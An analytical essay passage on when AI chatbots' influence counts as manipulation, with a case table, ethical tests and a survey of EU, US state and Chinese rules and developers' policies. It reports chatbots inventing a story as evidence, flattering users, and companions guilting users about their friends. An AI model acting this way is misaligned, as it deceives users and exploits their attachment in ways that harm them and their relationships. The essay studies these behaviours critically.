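Each definition has counterexamples, so asking several questions is more practical than relying on one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition and that influences resemble clear examples of it to varying degrees. The table applies six questions to the main cases. The last column is a judgement, because researchers rarely asked participants whether they approved.

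| Case | Is the aim disclosed? | Is anything false or invented? | Does it work through reasons? | Does it lean on attachment? | Who benefits? | Would the user endorse it once told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Musekeweya*, the Rwandan radio drama | Its lessons were easy to recognise | Openly fictional | Partly, but also through norms and feelings | Yes, to characters | Both communities | Probably |
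| GPT-4o on transgender rights | Its side soon became obvious, its tactics less so | At least one story with no source | Partly, but also through praise | No | Transgender people | Some would, but the simulated stories might annoy them |
| Claude on antisemitic theories | Obvious once it disagreed | Possibly a few errors | Mostly | No | Jews, and users who lose a false belief | Many would, but committed believers might not |
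| Political opponent who agrees | No | The person is invented | Partly, as an example of what opponents think | No | Supporters of the other party | Perhaps, if the view is common in that party |
| Persuasion towards the midpoint | No | The arguments were fact-checked | Yes, but from a one-sided selection | No | Unclear | Uncertain |
| Flattery about a quarrel | There may be no deliberate aim | Often an unsupported verdict | Rarely | It can, in a companion | The user's mood, and perhaps the company | Many enjoy it, but fewer would trust it |
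| Companion that resents the user's friends | No | The hurt feelings, as far as anyone knows | No | Yes | Probably the company | Mostly not, unless they chose the role |

The last case is the clearest manipulation. Guilt about leaving a chatbot is not a good reason to stay at home, and it sways a user only because he is attached to the chatbot. The case is less clear if he chose a possessive character, since he is then more like a person watching a play.

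Claude's conversations about antisemitism come closest to rational persuasion by Klenk's standard about reasons, because evidence about who owns the media bears directly on whether Jews control them. The chatbot that moved people towards the midpoint is harder to classify. Its arguments were accurate, but they were chosen to lead people to a position it didn't disclose. Susser and colleagues could object to the secrecy, but they would also have to show that the chatbot exploited some weakness. Telling people the aim at the start would remove much of the problem.

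GPT-4o's conversations about transgender rights mix good and bad methods of persuasion. Appealing to fairness gives participants a reason to agree. Praising them only after they agree mostly rewards agreement, and telling them about an invented mother presents false evidence. A developer could remove the praise and the invention and keep the appeal to fairness.

Flattery does badly on most of the questions, although it may be unintended. Just over half of the people who compared three chatbots wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, but liking it doesn't show that they would endorse it. It would be better to ask whether they still wanted its opinion after learning that it might have told the other person the same thing.

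### Does a good aim excuse the means?

Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Most people would allow this. One possible explanation is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed, in this case by saving lives. Another is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and the presumption fails here, as it does when a poker player bluffs.

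If the interrogator's manipulation is wrong but outweighed, he should still use an honest method if one would work, whereas if it isn't wrong at all, he has no moral reason to look for one. A second example suggests that the first explanation is often right. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend probably does the right thing, but it would have been better to help her without manipulation. An AI companion in his position could often do that, for example by showing Tonya what she wrote on the night she left.

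A good aim can therefore excuse manipulation when much is at stake and honest methods would fail. If the man told his companion that he was about to attack a neighbour, the companion could reasonably use a trick to delay him. Susser and colleagues accept such exceptions when a life is in immediate danger, but expect them to be rare.

The experiments on prejudice don't meet either condition. The benefits were modest and often faded within weeks. There is also good evidence that more honest methods can work. Debunking by an AI still worked when people knew that it would try to change their minds, and when it was limited to accurate arguments. Canvassers reduced prejudice with a video of a real woman, so there is little justification for having a chatbot invent one.

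Secrecy also carries a risk that these experiments couldn't measure. If long-term users learned that their companion had been trying to change their opinions all along, they might stop believing it even when it told them something true about their neighbours.

### Would it be acceptable from the other side?

People who want to influence others usually think their aim is good, so a rule that excuses manipulation for a good aim would excuse almost everybody. One remedy is to accept a method only if it would also be acceptable when used to argue for the opposite view. Suppose GPT-4o had argued against transgender rights and made up a story about a frightened girl in a changing room. Supporters of transgender rights would object to the made-up story as well as the conclusion, so they should also object to the invented mother.

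This test is useful because chatbots can persuade in either direction, and a company that builds a persuasive companion can't be sure who will write its instructions in five years.

Taken literally, however, the test is too strict. Most people would not accept a chatbot that argued for Holocaust denial, whatever method it used, but that doesn't mean Claude was wrong to argue against it. Only one side can rely on the evidence, which is why an instruction to use only accurate arguments weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories much more than it weakened debunking. Requiring both sides to be accurate is fair even though it hurts one side more.

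The test works better if people ask whether they would object to the method itself or only to the message. Noggle's discussion of the sincere racist supports this distinction. The racist's opinions deserve criticism, but that doesn't make every technique he uses manipulative. If opponents of immigration showed voters a video of a real man who had lost his job, and openly said why, supporters of immigration could dispute the conclusion without calling the video a trick.

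Much then depends on how people describe the method. The invented mother would be allowed under "telling a story" but not under "telling a true story". Even a true story can mislead if it is very unusual, so a reasonable description would include whether the story is typical and whether the user knows why the chatbot is telling it.

A method can also pass the test and still be bad. Someone who thinks all politics is manipulation may be happy for both sides to use guilt and flattery, and would accept companions that made conservatives and progressives equally afraid to disagree with their companions. Treating both sides alike prevents favouritism, but it doesn't rule out methods that are wrong whoever uses them. The questions in the table are therefore still necessary, above all whether the companion gives its user a reason or takes advantage of his attachment.

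## What laws and developers' rules allow

Laws now limit how an AI companion may influence its user's feelings about other people. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems of any type, while American states and China have written rules specifically for companion chatbots.

The EU's ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Legislators have since added further bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and concern sexual deepfakes, not persuasion, according to Radel-Cormann's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*.

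### The EU's ban, element by element

To show that a chatbot breaks Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish all of the following:

1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique materially distorts someone's behaviour, or aims to.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
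4. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets each element of the prohibitions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the Act is interpreted (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

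The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines give the example of a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, which is one way chatbots may learn to flatter. However, they exempt manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely harm. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, and in this respect it is broader than the philosophical accounts that require secrecy.

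A minor influence on behaviour is not enough. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider its effect on one particular person if the manipulation is personalised, as a companion's often would be. The guidelines mention effects on opinions and beliefs, but the Act requires a decision. A man who comes to dislike his immigrant neighbours may not have made a decision until he acts on that dislike, for example by refusing to rent a flat to one of them.

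The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and it can fall on someone other than the user. Authorities should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. According to the guidelines, a companion app could be causing significant harm if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, creating a risk of suicide. Significant harm is unlikely if the app only acts human to be more appealing, even if this keeps users more engaged.

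The ban also does not cover what the guidelines call lawful persuasion. This may appeal to both emotions and reason if the system is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge it for themselves.

### A chatbot that reduces prejudice

Suppose a company tells users that its companion will challenge prejudice against immigrants, and the companion does so with accurate arguments and true stories. A case against the company would fail on the first element, because the companion's conduct is close to what the guidelines describe as lawful persuasion. It would also fail on the last, because liking immigrants more is very unlikely to count as a significant harm.

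The second reason would still apply if the company kept its aim secret and let the companion tell stories about invented immigrants. Those stories might well count as a deceptive technique. But under the guidelines, the ban does not cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort. By the same reasoning, a secret campaign against prejudice would probably not break Article 5, although many users would feel manipulated if they found out.

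Other EU rules could still cover it. Data protection law requires companies to use personal data fairly, and a companion that based its arguments on what a user had confided would be using very personal data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this duty applies whether or not AI is involved. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't require companies to reveal what the AI is trying to change.

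The Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research, so it wouldn't prevent a team from testing covert persuasion on volunteers in Europe. A company that tested it on the customers of an existing app could not rely on that exemption.

### A companion that runs down the user's friends

Suppose a companion tells a woman night after night that her friends don't value her, and acts hurt whenever she goes out. After six months, she has stopped seeing her friends. This is a much better candidate for a ban, but an authority could struggle to establish several of the elements.

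The technique is the easiest part to prove, because making someone feel guilty about leaving exploits her attachment. The company might answer that the messages were an unintended result of training and that it had tried to prevent them. That defence would fail if the company's records showed that staff had known about such messages and kept them because they lengthened conversations. The company would have a better defence if she had deliberately chosen a possessive character.

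Next, the authority would have to link the messages to her decisions. She may have cancelled a dinner because of the companion, because she was tired, or because she had quarrelled with a friend before installing the app. The guidelines exclude changes caused by outside factors the provider could not have foreseen. Chat logs could show the order of events, but comparing users who received such messages with similar users who did not would provide stronger evidence.

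Most cases would probably fail on the question of harm. Losing touch with friends is not in itself one of the guidelines' categories of harm, so the authority would need to show something like depression or serious dependence. The trials provide only modest support, because flattery made people only slightly less satisfied with their social interactions and no trial has tested a chatbot that disparages friends. The guidelines treat scale as relevant but require a significant effect on individuals in each case, which weakens the argument that a small effect on millions of people is a large harm in total.

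The authority can act before the harm happens if it is reasonably likely. But the Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold as high and some of the conditions as very subjective.

A case involving a child would be easier. Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. One example in the guidelines is a humanlike system that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and distorts their understanding of human relationships. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under this rule, because anyone can be lonely. A lonely adult, who may have the most to lose, therefore has to rely on the more demanding rule.

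Consumer law may be more practical in some cases because it also prohibits misleading and aggressive practices but doesn't require significant harm. However, it protects people's decisions as customers, so it would apply better to a companion that begs a user not to cancel a subscription than to one that begs her not to go to dinner.

When the Commission asked member states whether to change the list of banned practices, most saw no need yet, partly because they had few concrete cases.

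### Laws written for companions

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The table shows how far the laws of California, New York and China address users' relationships with other people.

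| Law | In force in December 2026? | Main duties | Ties to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Yes | Disclosure, self-harm protocol, protections for minors | Not addressed |
| New York, Article 47 | Yes, since 5 November 2025 | Disclosure, self-harm protocol | Not addressed |
| New York, Article 48 | No, from 1 January 2027 | Ban on 12 kinds of feature for minors | Bars encouragement to self-isolate, and flattery |
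| China, Interim Measures | Yes, since 15 July 2026 | Safety assessments, limits on content for minors | Addresses emotional dependence |

California's SB 243 requires companies to give clear notice that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have procedures for users who mention suicide or self-harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and restrict sexual content, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A companion could follow all of these rules and still tell a 15-year-old that his friends are using him.

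Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter California law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. Companies will have to either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The bills Newsom signed that day also limit chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). A time limit could leave teenagers more time for friends, but it doesn't affect what the chatbot says about those friends.

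New York's existing law is similar to SB 243 in this respect. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a companion to have a protocol for suicidal users and to tell users, at the start and every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human. The experiments on flattery suggest that such notices do little to weaken a chatbot's influence.

### New York's ban on flattery

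The law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 goes much further. Its full text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, several of which directly concern users' relationships. A chatbot may not flatter a minor, claim to have a personal relationship with them, suggest that it has human emotions, or encourage them to isolate themselves or keep their conversations secret.

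The law applies to almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, including those not sold as companions, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. A company may offer the banned features only to users it has established to be adults, relying on more than their own statement of age. The law therefore protects minors and also adults whose age the company hasn't established. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

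A companion that sulked when a teenager went out would break at least two of New York's rules, and nobody would have to prove that the teenager lost any friends. The main advantage over the EU's approach is that New York regulates what the chatbot outputs, which an inspector can test with invented users. The EU's ban depends on effects that are hard to trace. New York will have difficulty deciding what counts as flattery. A chatbot that tells a girl her apology to her sister was thoughtful may be flattering her or giving an accurate opinion, and researchers who measure sycophancy disagree about similar cases.

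The law also rules out some of what a good companion might do. It bars unprompted questions about the user's emotions and any use of personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago. If a boy described a quarrel with his brother on Monday, the companion could not ask on Wednesday whether they had made up, or use Monday's account to notice that he now tells the story differently. Legislators may reasonably have decided that the risks of an attentive chatbot outweigh the benefits for children. This protection does not cover adults who verify their age, so a companion can use what they said in earlier sessions.

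### China's measures

China's Interim Measures cover services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication in continuous emotional interaction with users (Xinhua, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors*, 2026). The measures bar these services from producing content for minors that encourages unsafe behaviour, triggers extreme emotional responses or promotes harmful habits.

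China requires companies to assess a service's safety and report to the authorities before launching it, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*. These assessments could in principle cover whether users see less of their families. California's SB 243 imposes no comparable duty, but it requires companies to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027.

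Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent before the measures. This brings the measures closer to the subject of relationships than a disclosure rule is. But dependence is a different problem from hostility to other people. A widower may depend heavily on a companion that keeps urging him to ring his daughter, and someone who opens an app once a month can come away despising a colleague.

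### What developers promise

Some developers' rules deal with adults' relationships more directly than the American laws do. In October 2025 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to add a section on respecting users' real-world ties. The section is meant to discourage language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, and its examples include relationship advice and loneliness. Under the Model Spec, a model also should not be sycophantic or steer users towards its own agenda.

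Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reason. It suggests a test similar to philosophers' disclosure question: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. The constitution permits reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while helping them find other support.

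A companion that disparaged a user's friends would therefore go against both documents, even without proof of significant harm. OpenAI's section focuses on the outcome to avoid, isolation, while Anthropic's rules mostly concern the method of influence and whether the user would approve of it.

Character.AI, which is closer to a pure companion company, responded to criticism mainly with an age limit. In November 2025, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters. This protects teenagers but not adults from possessive characters, such as one that objects to the user's friends.

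Companies can rewrite these rules, and their models may not follow them. The closest thing to an independent check is a test that Klem and Peters ran in spring 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published the rules described here. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT and Claude often cleared both people in the same quarrel of blame. Klem and Peters were measuring sycophancy rather than compliance with the rules, and they allowed the models only two answers. Still, a model that followed a rule against sycophancy perfectly should not have contradicted itself so often. Testing the rules on relationships would require long conversations in which an invented user gradually withdraws from friends, with judges checking whether the model detects this.

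### Could such rules forbid honesty?

A rule against changing how users feel about other people could keep a companion from speaking up when it should, for example when a manager says he would never hire a transgender person. A company that fears a large fine may prefer its companion to change the subject.

The EU's ban gives companies little reason for this. It restricts techniques and harmful effects, not opinions, and under the guidelines authorities should interpret it narrowly. A companion can openly disagree with the manager, explain why and let him answer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules against sycophancy also favour this, since agreeing with him to keep him happy would be sycophantic.

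The objection is stronger against New York's new law, which bars outputs framed as the chatbot's personal opinions or emotional appeals. If a 15-year-old mocked a Muslim classmate, the companion could correct a false claim about Islam or ask what the classmate had actually done, but it would risk breaking the law by saying, "I think that was unkind." The ban on flattery would discourage it from joining in the mockery, but a company could satisfy both rules with a bland reply that does nothing to change the teenager's view of the classmate.

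Legislators could narrow the rule to cover emotional appeals a chatbot makes on its own behalf, but not those it makes on behalf of other people. A chatbot that says "I'll be lonely if you go" is using a user's sympathy to keep them in the app. If it says "She may have felt humiliated", it is prompting the user to consider a real person's feelings, and the user can ask her whether it is true.
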